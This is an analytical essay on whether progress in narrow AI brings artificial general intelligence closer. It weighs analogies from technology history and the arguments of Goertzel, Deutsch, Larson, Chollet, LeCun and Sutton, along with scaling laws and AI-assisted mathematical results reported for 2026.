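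A tall building can help research on flight without itself coming any closer to flying. Gustave Eiffel dropped test objects from his tower to measure air resistance, and in 1909 he built a wind tunnel at its foot, where he later tested wings and propellers. One weakness of Deutsch's comparison is that people have often built things before they understood them in detail. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines a century before Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work heat can do. Another is that making a building taller does nothing to select for flight, whereas training changes a neural network's internal workings whenever it makes an error. This is a reason to expect more from training than from adding floors, though it doesn't show that training can produce general intelligence.

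Doctorow's blacksmith has a real counterpart. James Watt had trouble getting a smooth enough cylinder for his steam engine until John Wilkinson bored one with a machine based on his own method for making cannon. The tool Watt needed came from a different narrow trade, which nobody had thought of as a step toward engines. Doctorow's picture of machine learning has aged less well. His example was a phone that learns to suggest "darling" after "hey". Developers train large language models on a version of that task, and the models now translate and prove theorems. He did allow that statistical inference sometimes "approximates" comprehension, so good performance alone would not refute him. His case therefore rests on what comprehension is, which the analogy with horses can't settle.

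By Kokotajlo's measure, Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, should have beaten the Wright brothers in 1903. His engine was more than four times as powerful as theirs and about as heavy, but his airplane crashed into the Potomac River twice that autumn. The Wrights had better wings and a way to steer, which the measure left out. It was still informative, because a good engine was necessary. The Wrights also learned from birds, as Brooks points out in a passage reproduced in New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks on compromising about human-level AI* (2022). He adds that studying flying animals still informs aircraft design, for example the small upturned wingtips on recent jets.

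The Wrights' success with powered flight may also be the wrong comparison for AGI, which is defined by its range of abilities. Airplanes fly faster and carry more than any bird, but they can't land on a twig, find their own fuel or heal. Someone who wanted a machine that could do everything a bird can would call an airplane narrow.

Alexander's comparison with rats has a similar problem. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a rat's about 200 million, but neuron count alone can't explain the difference in intelligence. Long-finned pilot whales have roughly twice as many neurons as people do in the neocortex, the part of the brain most associated with thought. A rat is also already a generalist that finds food, avoids predators, learns its way around and raises young. At most, the comparison supports the claim that a small general intelligence can grow into a larger one. It doesn't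 show whether a narrow system such as a chess program can become a general one. Deutsch drew a different conclusion from biological closeness. Because apes lack the ability he has in mind and their DNA is so similar to ours, he thought it plausible that a single idea was missing.

Organic synthesis is the analogy that best supports continuity between narrow and strong AI. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a molecule of eight atoms that chemists had known only from living things. By 1972 Robert Woodward, Albert Eschenmoser and about a hundred colleagues had worked out how to make vitamin B12, which has 181. Reactions that chemists developed for one molecule helped them make others, so urea was a real first step, even though a skeptic could have dismissed it as trivial on the ground that living matter is different in kind. But the B12 chemists knew the structure they were trying to build,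 because Dorothy Hodgkin had worked it out in the 1950s, and AI researchers have no comparable description of a general intelligence.

### Why analogies cannot settle the question

An analogy for independence is an example of two problems where success at one did not lead to success at the other. One good example is enough to refute the idea that steady improvement at something related must eventually reach the goal, so it shows that AI and AGI *could* be independent. To show that they *are*, a critic needs the further premise that today's AI is to AGI as airplanes are to reaching the Moon. We know from physics that better airplanes won't reach the Moon, but no accepted theory establishes the same about AI and AGI, so the critic has to assume it.

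Analogies on the other side have the same gap. Wöhler's synthesis of urea shows that a supposed difference in kind can turn out to be a long series of manageable steps, but it doesn't show that intelligence is like this. Brooks and Kokotajlo both draw on the history of aviation, and both give an important role to engines with enough power for their weight. But Brooks compares deep neural networks to the engine and AGI to reaching the Moon, while Kokotajlo compares powerful AI to flight itself. We can't tell from the history of aviation which comparison is right.

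People who use analogies to argue that AGI is a separate problem from narrow AI also disagree about how long AGI will take. Brooks wrote that human-level intelligence would be out of reach "for a long, long time", but this doesn't follow from his point that the depth of the gravity well is unknown, since the well may be shallow. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he still predicted that a robot that seems as intelligent as a dog would arrive no earlier than 2048. Deutsch, by contrast, wrote that one idea might be enough to achieve AGI.

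Brooks was candid about his comparison: "I started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works." The history of technology is large enough to contain an analogy for almost any belief. If a clever writer could find a fitting one whether or not AGI is near, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and the analogy should barely change a forecast. A fairer method would be to choose many pairs of technologies without knowing how they turned out and count how often the first led to the second, though this would give only a starting estimate for AI.

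We can check in AI's own history whether narrow work has supplied parts to broader systems. In August 2026, Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* traced today's language models back to a 1943 mathematical model of a neuron, by way of the neural networks that replaced older methods of labeling images in 2012. Labeling images is a narrow task, so by Brooks's account, a narrow line of work led to the broadest AI systems that now exist. This history doesn't rule out his comparison of those systems to airplanes.

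## Could AGI need something that narrow systems lack?

A critic can argue without an analogy by naming something that general intelligence requires and explaining why improving narrow systems won't supply it. The broadest such claim is Goertzel's 2014 "core AGI hypothesis", that building broad intelligence differs in kind from building narrower intelligence. For him, broad intelligence includes strong generalization, the ability to apply what a system has learned to situations unlike the ones it learned from. Goertzel reports that most researchers at the AGI conferences, which began in 2006, have worked under some version of this hypothesis. But many of those who came to AGI after the success of deep neural networks expect to reach it by improving these networks step by step.

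The hypothesis leaves open what the difference is. To support the independence view, a critic has to say what is missing.

### Components that only work together

Goertzel's own answer grew out of a question he and Wigmore asked in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011). They wanted to know why nobody had found a convincing test for being, say, halfway to AGI. Researchers had suggested making coffee in an unfamiliar house, answering questions about a story, passing the elementary school reading curriculum, and learning to play an arbitrary video game. For any given test, some researchers thought a machine would have to be far along the path to AGI to pass, while others thought a program built just for that test could probably pass it. The only way to find out was for many people to spend a long time trying hard to build such a program.

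Their explanation starts from *cognitive synergy*, the hypothesis that general intelligence depends on many components working together and largely fails when some are missing. They imagined an AGI with ten critical components. With all ten it has human-level intelligence, with eight it is severely impaired, and with six or seven it may do hardly anything. They didn't believe in a definite list of ten and expected that many different sets of components could work, but they thought any such set would behave roughly like this.

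They gave no formula, but a hypothetical one shows the effect. Suppose each of the ten components has a quality between 0 (missing) and 1 (as good as it needs to be), and the system's overall ability is the product of these qualities.

| Quality of each of the ten components | Overall ability (illustration) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Engineers who improve every component from 0.5 to 0.8 have closed more than half the gap, but the system can still do very little, and most of the visible improvement comes as they close the rest.

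Goertzel and Wigmore then added a stronger assumption and called the result "tricky cognitive synergy". They supposed that, for any given task, someone can build a program that is simpler than six of the ten components and does the task better than those six do. They thought this plausible because a component that has to cooperate with many others must be more flexible than one that works alone, which makes it harder to build. They had found this in their work on OpenCog, Goertzel's AGI project.

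In the illustration, suppose a program for answering questions about stories needs only three specialized parts, each at 0.8. Its ability is about 0.51, which is higher than that of an AGI whose ten components are all at 0.9. A different narrow program will outperform the AGI on the next test for the same reason, and this will continue until the AGI is nearly finished. If intelligence works this way, a narrow program's success on a test is poor evidence that AGI is near. Its parts may not be much use in an AGI either, because nobody designed them to work together.

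Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers shouldn't worry much about producing impressive intermediate results. Developers who have no such results have a reason to favor this conclusion. In the illustration, components at 0.3 and components at 0.6 both give an ability below 0.01, so a sponsor could not tell a promising project from a hopeless one. Goertzel and Wigmore acknowledged that they had proved nothing, and said they would celebrate if someone found a good measure of partial progress.

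In the discussion that followed, Russell Wallace suggested a test made up of many different tasks, since the aim is to measure generality. Goertzel answered that the ranking would depend on how much weight each task received. This is a problem when two systems have different strengths, but not when one is better at nearly everything.

Large language models are a harder problem for the hypothesis. They can answer questions about stories and pass school reading tests, and Goertzel wrote in 2023 that they could do quite a few things that many experts had expected to require overall human-level competence. He could take this as confirmation that systems far from AGI can pass the tests, because he regards language models as narrow systems with a very wide scope, not as unfinished AGIs. But the 2011 argument was about simple programs built for one task, and a language model is neither simple nor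 built for one task. Engineers used to build separate programs for translating, summarizing and answering questions, but a single model now does all three, usually better. The ten-component example doesn't allow for a system that is useful across so many tasks while lacking important human abilities.

GPT-5 scored 57 percent overall on the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, despite scoring zero on storing new long-term memories. If overall ability were the product of the separate abilities, that one zero would have made the model useless. People can have similar gaps. After a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He still scored above average on an intelligence test and could hold a conversation, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life.

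Cases like these suggest a milder kind of synergy, in which a missing component hardly affects some tasks but makes others, especially long ones, impossible. AGI could still arrive rather suddenly, when engineers supply the last few components. But partial systems would be useful along the way, and people could see at least some of the progress.

### Deutsch on creating explanations

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch says he thinks present AI lacks the ability to create explanations. He gives the example of early humans learning to make fire. Someone who watches an elder cut a groove in a piece of wood and fill it with dry kindling can't learn the skill just by copying the movements. The learner has to guess what the elder is trying to achieve and how each action helps, and then correct the guess. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that people create all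 new knowledge by this mixture of conjecture and criticism. He considers Bayes's rule inadequate for this because it can only adjust or choose among existing guesses.

Deutsch then argues that AI developers work in the opposite direction. Every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's 1948 design, he writes, has come from restricting programs more narrowly to lines of play likely to reach a fixed goal. An AGI could choose the most interesting move over the winning one, invent a new game, or refuse to play. A chess program is good at chess because its designers have ruled out all such ideas. More generally, developers choose a testable objective and train a program to meet it, but Deutsch thinks an AGI must be able to create and revise its own objectives. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarizes a talk in which Deutsch said that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI"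 and that, as a computer program, AI is the opposite of AGI.

This goes further than the independence view, because it implies that some work on narrow AI leads away from AGI. But people also ignore most possibilities. Dreyfus thought that a chess player's ability to notice an undefended rook without examining everything else was a mark of human intelligence.

The best reply to Deutsch is that evolution produced intelligence without a theory of it. Natural selection favors whatever helps genes spread, which is about as fixed as a criterion can be, yet it produced people who take vows of celibacy and invent board games. The criterion that shapes a system therefore need not become the system's own goal or limit what it can think about.

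Deutsch's account of human origins makes this reply stronger. He argues that the benefits of innovation can't have driven the evolution of the human brain, because there was almost no innovation for hundreds of thousands of years. In his view, selection favored people who could preserve cultural knowledge by accurately copying others, and creativity first appeared as a by-product because copying complex behavior required it. Developers train language models to predict what people wrote, which is also a kind of copying, so Deutsch needs to explain why this training couldn't also produce creativity.

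Deutsch could answer that a model copies the words of people who have already done the understanding, whereas a child has to work out the purpose of an action from scratch. He could also say that we can infer little about the odds from one success, because we could only be here to discuss evolution if it had produced intelligent beings, however improbable that was. The example of evolution therefore shows that AGI doesn't strictly require a theory of intelligence, but not that gradient descent will produce AGI. Deutsch considers evolving AGIs from ape-like AIs in a virtual world. He objects that a successful experiment would cause vast suffering, not that it would be bound to fail.

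Deutsch's point about objectives also has a possible answer. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), James Manyika, a Google executive, asks how a machine could do curiosity-driven research when nobody can specify the goal in advance. LeCun replies that a machine could estimate how reliable its own predictions are, try the actions whose results it is least sure of, and correct itself when it is wrong. He compares this to infants of about eight months, who throw toys off their high chairs and watch them fall. A system following this one fixed rule could keep finding new things to investigate, but someone else would still have chosen the rule, and Deutsch thinks an AGI must be free to reject such rules.

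### Larson on guessing

Larson states the independence view plainly in his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He writes that success with narrow applications "gets us not one step closer to general intelligence" (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?*).

His reason is that machines have only two of the three kinds of inference. *Deduction* draws out what must be true if the premises are. *Induction* generalizes from examples. *Abduction* is guessing an explanation. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described it roughly like this: we observe a surprising fact, notice that it would be unsurprising if a certain hypothesis were true, and so have reason to suspect that it is. For example, someone who comes home to a wet kitchen floor may suspect a burst pipe or, remembering that the dog was thirsty, a spilled water bowl. Nobody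 has a complete list of possible explanations, and almost any knowledge might be relevant. According to Tech Monitor, Larson also sees abduction in the scientific breakthroughs that overturn earlier beliefs.

AI researchers have tried to program abduction. In *Abductive inference*, Larson told TechTalks that the "abductive logic programming" of the 1980s and 1990s was really a form of deduction, and that later systems for reasoning about causes with probabilities were forms of induction. He also classes machine learning as induction. Pietsch, in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, says the same of language models, arguing that they infer general relationships from an enormous number of particular cases without any built-in assumptions about language.

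A review from the Independent Institute reduces the book to a short argument: human-level intelligence requires abduction, nobody knows how to program abduction, and therefore computers don't have human-level intelligence. The second step is weak because developers may not need a theory of abduction to train a system that can do it. Neural networks learned to translate from examples, even though nobody knows how to write down the rules of good translation, and evolution produced intelligence without a theory of it.

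The way a system learns does not determine what kind of inference it can make afterward. Medical students learn partly from large numbers of past cases, which is induction, and then use what they have learned to guess what is wrong with a new patient, which is abduction. We need experiments to find out whether language models can do the same. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, July 2026) introduced a new test of this ability and described the ability as still poorly understood.

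Even if the argument is sound, it only shows that computers lack human-level intelligence. To conclude that narrow success brings us "not one step closer", Larson also needs to show that progress in induction contributes nothing to abduction. That is implausible, because we couldn't suspect the pipe or the dog without having learned what tends to make floors wet.

### What the mathematics of 2026 adds

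Mathematical research is a good test of both claims because mathematicians have to find new ideas. In the Oxford Martin School version of his 2012 essay, Deutsch listed understanding why there are infinitely many prime numbers among the things only a brain can do.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, list some of what AI did in mathematics in 2026. In May it disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October hundreds of solutions to other open problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, noted that a week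 earlier forecasters had still been predicting a proof in 2035 (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

These results are a serious problem for Larson. Someone looking for a proof has to guess intermediate statements from which the theorem would follow, which resembles abduction as Peirce described it. If the AI systems guessed by abduction, machine learning can produce abduction. If they used only induction, induction is enough for discoveries that generations of mathematicians had failed to make, and it is less clear why general intelligence needs anything else.

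A defender of Larson can point out that bad guesses are unusually easy to catch in mathematics. The Riemann proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so a system can make an enormous number of guesses and throw away the ones that fail. The owner of the wet floor has no such checker, and neither does a historian or a detective. Yudkowsky expected the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". He meant this as a warning, since he thinks AI research can be tested this way. But his prediction also fits Deutsch's description of AI as a technology for meeting testable objectives.

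Deutsch can add that a proof does not always explain why a theorem is true. Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago reacted similarly in July, after Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain functions built from polynomials can be reversed. He told Fortune (2026) that one can check the result is correct, but it would be nice to be able to "tell a story" about it. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should give people insight they can share, and that the AI proofs have not done so.

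But the fact that people don't yet understand a proof is weak evidence that it contains no explanation. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted he hadn't tried to keep the proof short and that most of it was probably unnecessary. Five days after the first version, one of 76,000 lines appeared, which was less than half a percent of the original length. Human mathematicians also often find a clumsy proof first and a clear one years later. The mathematician Terence Tao has urged his colleagues to give more credit for this second stage, in which a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof".

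In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had solved quantum gravity (the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum mechanics) and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. The choice of problem matters to Deutsch because he holds that human thinking is primarily about "choosing motivations".

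The results of 2026 only partly meet that standard, because people chose most of the problems. A small exception came in August, when Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had unexpectedly made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis says that all the "nontrivial zeros" of a certain function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 percent of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2 percent. In Axios's *AI is changing math* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, called this "interesting mathematical research", as opposed to solving specific problems that people feed into the system. Still, the new problem was very close to the one Claude had been given. In remarks quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company's own model wasn't building new branches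 of mathematics.

Deutsch's claim about choosing problems therefore survives, but it is narrower than his 2012 claim that there had been "no progress whatever" toward AGI. Anyone who says the same of the years since must argue that machines were just as likely to make these discoveries whether or not they had come any closer to creating explanations. That is harder to believe because the machines did more than search through a list of known methods.

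### Chollet on skill and learning

François Chollet's objection concerns what people measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task, however great, doesn't show how intelligent a system is, because developers can "buy" skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring *skill-acquisition efficiency* instead, which is how much skill a system gains on new tasks for a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. Leaving out the technical details, his formula is the average, over a range of tasks, of

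(skill reached × generalization difficulty) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is high when the test situations differ greatly from those the system has already encountered. A system therefore gets little credit for repeating what it has seen or for using a solution its programmers supplied.

Tic-tac-toe shows how a program can get its skill from either built-in knowledge or experience. The game has only a few thousand possible positions, so a programmer can write a table with the best move for each. A program that looks up its moves in the table never loses, but it has learned nothing and can't play any other game. The programmer could also let the program fill in the table from millions of examples, and it would play just as well. No table could cover every position in Go or every possible conversation. But the more examples a system has trained on, the less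 often it meets something really new, so it can score higher without getting better at handling novelty.

Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 rounds and the other after 20 million. A benchmark that measures only how well they play would rank them equally. If neither had any relevant built-in knowledge, the first would be a million times as efficient by the formula above, and it would probably adapt better if the rules changed. He also argued that the intelligence behind a chess program belongs largely to the people who developed it. In 1962, Bar-Hillel had made a similar complaint about Samuel's checkers program.

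This is hard to apply to language models, mainly because it is unclear what counts as experience. Evolution shaped a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, and Chollet counts the result as built-in knowledge. A defender of language models can argue that pretraining plays the same role. Pretraining is enormously expensive, but developers do it only once. The finished model can then often pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's message, with no further change to its weights. A model learns far less efficiently than a child if we count all its training text as experience, but it may learn quite efficiently if we treat pretraining as its evolution.

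The comparison isn't entirely fair to children, because a model's training text contains many examples of chess problems and tax forms, while our ancestors evolved without either. A model that seems to learn such a task quickly may be partly recalling those examples. To reduce this problem, Chollet designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles that require no knowledge beyond basics nearly everyone has, such as counting and the idea of an object.

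Efficiency matters because some tasks offer few examples. A doctor facing the first outbreak of a new disease has only a few patients to learn from, and a new company may go bankrupt before it can try many strategies. A machine that needed a million examples of everything might eventually learn the whole human range of tasks if it could easily get them, but for tasks like these the examples don't exist. A system that can't learn from a few cases would therefore fall short of AGI, however many skills it had.

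Chollet gives a good reason to distrust a count of the tasks that machines have mastered. But he doesn't show that narrow AI and AGI are independent. Learning efficiency is a matter of degree, and research on a narrow problem could produce a method that improves it in general.

### LeCun on world models and planning

LeCun directs his criticism at language models in particular. He has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain, but he expects this to take "a few conceptual breakthroughs", not just bigger versions of current systems. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is named after "advanced machine intelligence", his term for the kind of intelligence found in animals and people. He therefore has a stake in this view, while companies that sell language models have a stake in the opposite one.

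LeCun thinks the main thing narrow systems lack is a *world model*, which he defines as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and a possible action. A machine with a good world model can plan by searching for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will achieve a given goal, even in a situation that is new to it. LeCun says a pure language model doesn't do this. It produces one word after another, and developers have to train it for all the situations it may encounter. Because there is no end to the questions people can ask, a model that seems brilliant may fail on a simple one.

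LeCun doesn't think that developers can fix this by training the same kind of model on video. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is limited. But even a black-and-white picture 64 pixels on each side has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible versions, a number with more than 1,200 digits. Most of the details in a real video are also unpredictable, such as how each leaf on a tree moves. He therefore wants machines to learn which details to ignore. Physicists do this when they predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without knowing where any of the molecules are.

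His proposed design, called JEPA, has one network that turns its input into an abstract summary, and another that predicts the next summary instead of the next picture. During training, the first network can make prediction easy by producing the same summary for every input, so developers have to find ways to prevent this.

Those who disagree with LeCun argue that predicting text already forces a network to build a model of whatever the text describes. Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training a small language model on written records of moves in the board game Othello. They never gave it the rules or showed it a board, but they found a representation of the board in the network's activity. When they altered that representation, the model's moves changed to fit the altered board, which showed that it was using the representation to play. Predicting sequences can therefore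 produce a world model, at least in a very simple world.

The result may not hold in messier settings. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a similar model on directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. It almost always gave valid turns, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its answers, they found many streets that don't exist. The model also did much worse when they forced it to take detours. It had become skilled at giving directions without the accurate map it needed to cope with changes, as both LeCun and Chollet would expect.

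The two sides disagree less about planning than they seem to. Many current systems write out their reasoning, try several approaches and keep the best. LeCun accepts that this is a kind of search, but calls it very primitive and says that some of these systems are no longer pure language models. His critics can agree that they are no longer pure language models and reply that the additions were enough. Claude contributed to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without an existing solution to copy, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers must prepare a model for every situation.

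Mathematics is also where a machine least needs a world model, because Lean works out the exact consequences of every step. A robot making coffee in a stranger's kitchen has to predict for itself what will happen if it pulls a stuck drawer harder or fills the pot to the brim, and some mistakes can't be undone. LeCun's case is therefore strongest for physical tasks, about which the discoveries of 2026 provide very little evidence.

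Even if LeCun is right, language models may still have contributed to AGI. Their pretraining is a form of *self-supervised learning*, which needs no labels from people. LeCun had promoted this method for years and was surprised that its greatest success came with text rather than video. JEPA also uses it, so the success of the language models he criticizes shows how much a machine can learn by a method he wants to keep.

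## Why might narrow progress also be general progress?

Like LeCun, defenders of the continuity view distinguish AI programs from the methods that produce them. They concede that most of the programs are narrow but argue that the methods are not.

### The learner and what it learns

Scott Alexander argued this in 2021, in an Astral Codex Ten post comparing human brains with rat brains. He was answering readers who denied that narrow AI leads toward strong AI. One wrote that algorithms "quite literally lack the necessary components" of a general intelligence. Alexander suspected that such readers were picturing something like a formula for parole decisions, which combines a few numbers about the crime and the offender. He agreed that such a formula will never become intelligent, and that it makes no sense even to ask it to play chess. But a system that learns Go involves two programs, the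 learning algorithm and the Go player it produces.

The learning algorithm of DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) starts with a neural network whose weights are random, so its first games are nonsense. The network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who is winning. As in AlphaGo, these guide a search, which usually finds a better move than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the probabilities closer to the search's choices and the estimates closer to the game's actual result. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

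Only the rules and the board layout in this loop are specific to Go. DeepMind also ran it on chess and on shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and within a day each new program had overtaken the champion program in its game. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go.

Alexander thought AlphaZero's learning algorithm was neither narrow nor general. It could learn any board game like Go, but not how to invent a rocket, because it couldn't practice rocket design by playing against itself. He expected learning algorithms to become more general in stages. The first learn only Go, the next any board game, and the next any board or video game. Then come algorithms that learn skills such as writing and art, which is where he placed the AI of 2021. Later ones learn any game or skill, then whole fields and careers. The last can do all this and can also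 find their way around the world and pursue long-term goals.

A critic can accept all of AI's progress so far and still object that a general method may keep producing narrow systems forever. With ordinary programming, for example, people can in principle write a program for anything a computer can do, but decades of it produced separate programs, such as payroll software and word processors, that couldn't do each other's jobs. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly described MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, as a general framework for training specialized players, not a general player. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put Ord's point to Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in *Richard Sutton* (2025).

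Sutton answered that DeepMind had chosen to train one player per game, and that nothing in the idea of learning from reward requires this. But he also said that researchers have no good automatic way to make a network generalize well from one situation to another. He thinks that when a network does generalize well, it is because people have adjusted it until it did. Drexler (2019) reached the related conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* that even an ideal general learning algorithm "would enable but not entail" any particular ability, because time, information and computing resources are limited.

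The objection is right that a general method does not guarantee a general product. The word "forever" is harder to defend, because developers can give the same kind of method a broader task. In July 2021 DeepMind trained agents on about 700,000 different games in a simulated world. Alexander noted that the agents could make a decent first attempt at games they had not trained on, such as hide-and-seek and capture the flag. Predicting the next word of any text is an even broader task. Chollet could reply that a broader task only covers more of what the system will meet later, and does not make the system better at learning what the task left out.

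### The Bitter Lesson

In AI research, general methods have often competed with methods built for one task. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of work in the field that general methods that use more computation are the most effective "by a large margin".

Sutton's first example was chess, where programs that researchers had spent years building around human understanding of the game lost to deep search on special hardware. A similar shift happened in Go about 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military research agency, statistical methods that did far more computation beat entries with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers designed detectors for edges and simple shapes, then discarded them for neural networks that learn which features to detect.

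Each time, Sutton saw that building in knowledge helped at first and satisfied the researcher, but then progress leveled off and a rival program that relied on search or learning overtook the one with built-in knowledge. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. If that price halves every 18 months, the same money buys about a hundred times as much computation after ten years. A program that gets stronger with more computation therefore improves whenever chips get faster, without the work a researcher has to put into each improvement made by writing better rules.

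The contests were over narrow tasks, but the winning methods also worked elsewhere. This supports the continuity view whether or not anyone was trying to build AGI. McCarthy drew the opposite lesson from chess, complaining that tournaments drove out general techniques such as dividing a position into parts. He used "general" for ways of thinking that people bring to many problems, while Sutton uses it for procedures that work on many problems and improve with computation. AlphaZero's success in three games favors Sutton, since the program combined search with learning and didn't rely on human strategies.

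The lesson has limits, some of which Sutton points out himself. Modern vision networks still use a human design called convolution, which applies the same small set of weights to every part of a picture, so a network that can recognize an ear in one corner can recognize it in another. Sutton also told Patel that the lesson is an observation about one period of history and need not hold for the next 70 years. And because it is only a comparison between methods, search and learning could keep beating hand-built knowledge at every task and still fall short of AGI.

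### The scaling hypothesis

Supporters of the *scaling hypothesis* expect generality to emerge as developers apply the methods used in narrow AI with larger networks, more data and more computation, without any new principle.

Their main quantitative evidence comes from work that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2020. They found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as training computation grows, roughly as

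L ∝ C^(−0.05)

where L is the error and C is the computation. Ten times the computation lowers the error by about 11 percent, and a thousand times lowers it by about 29 percent.

Supporters argue that even small improvements in a language model's predictions matter, because the errors that remain are the ones that take intelligence to remove. Even a small model can learn which words usually follow "the". To predict what comes after "437 + 288 =", a model must either have seen that sum before or be able to add. GPT-3 (2020) had much the same design as GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times larger, and it could do simple sums and translate after seeing a few examples in its input. Alexander was impressed that OpenAI's programs could write essays, compose music and make pictures by applying one "blob of learning-ability" to different collections of data.

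Kaplan's formula gives the average error on the next word, but it doesn't predict which abilities will appear, or when. O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* suggests that enlarging one kind of ability may produce only more of that ability. A smooth trend can also end without warning. The clock speeds of computer processors rose for decades, then leveled off in the mid-2000s when faster chips became too hot and expensive to be worth making. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* makes the milder complaint that scaling raises average performance but surprising errors persist. A legal assistant might trust a model because it handles 95 percent of contract reviews very well, and then miss its confident mistake about a routine clause.

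The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI after investments of around half a trillion dollars. He was right about pure scaling, meaning making the same kind of model bigger, but by then developers were also relying on reinforcement learning. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 learned through reinforcement learning to search the web and use other tools as part of its reasoning. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 came from systems with additions of this kind, so they don't show that pretraining alone would have been enough.

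But reinforcement learning is also a general method that makes use of more computation, so the strict scaling hypothesis has done worse than the Bitter Lesson. A looser version, which allows any general method to be added along the way, has done well so far. It is hard to refute, though, because its supporters can answer every failure by asking for more computation. To make it testable, they would have to say in advance which ability should appear at what scale.

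### Sutton on language models

Many people cite the Bitter Lesson as a reason to build bigger language models, but Sutton himself has doubts. He told Patel that it is "an interesting question" whether language models are an example of the lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also put human knowledge into a machine, because they learn from what people have written. In that respect they resemble the old chess programs. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models.

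He objects that a language model learns to predict what a person would say next rather than what will happen next. An animal that tries something sees the result and can correct its expectations. A model predicting text has no effect on the world and no goal that would make one reply better than another. Patel answers that reinforcement learning does give models a goal, at least in mathematics, where developers can reward correct answers. He also thinks text might be the right place to start. A network with random weights would almost never produce a correct proof, so there would be nothing to reward. A model that has read a lot of mathematics gets some answers right from the beginning.

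Sutton agreed that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad in principle, but said that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad" because people get locked into it. AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, does not fully fit this claim. AlphaZero used no human games and became stronger, as Sutton would expect. But DeepMind produced AlphaZero less than two years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so its researchers were not locked in for long.

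By 2026 Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says that they first made enormous scaling possible, but that the internet is finite and the world is "massively bigger" than anything stored on it. He calls them a breakthrough in the use of language, which he estimates is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". His main complaint is that their weights never change during use. In July 2026 he and Javed, his former student, founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* quotes him as saying that current deep learning is "weak and inefficient" and needs "fundamentally new ideas".

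One obstacle is that new training tends to erase old skills. Sutton proposes giving every weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely change, and continually adding units with random weights, so that the network always has new units to learn with. Because the learning speeds are themselves learned during training, Javed expects that engineers will have to train a new language model from scratch rather than add this method to an existing one.

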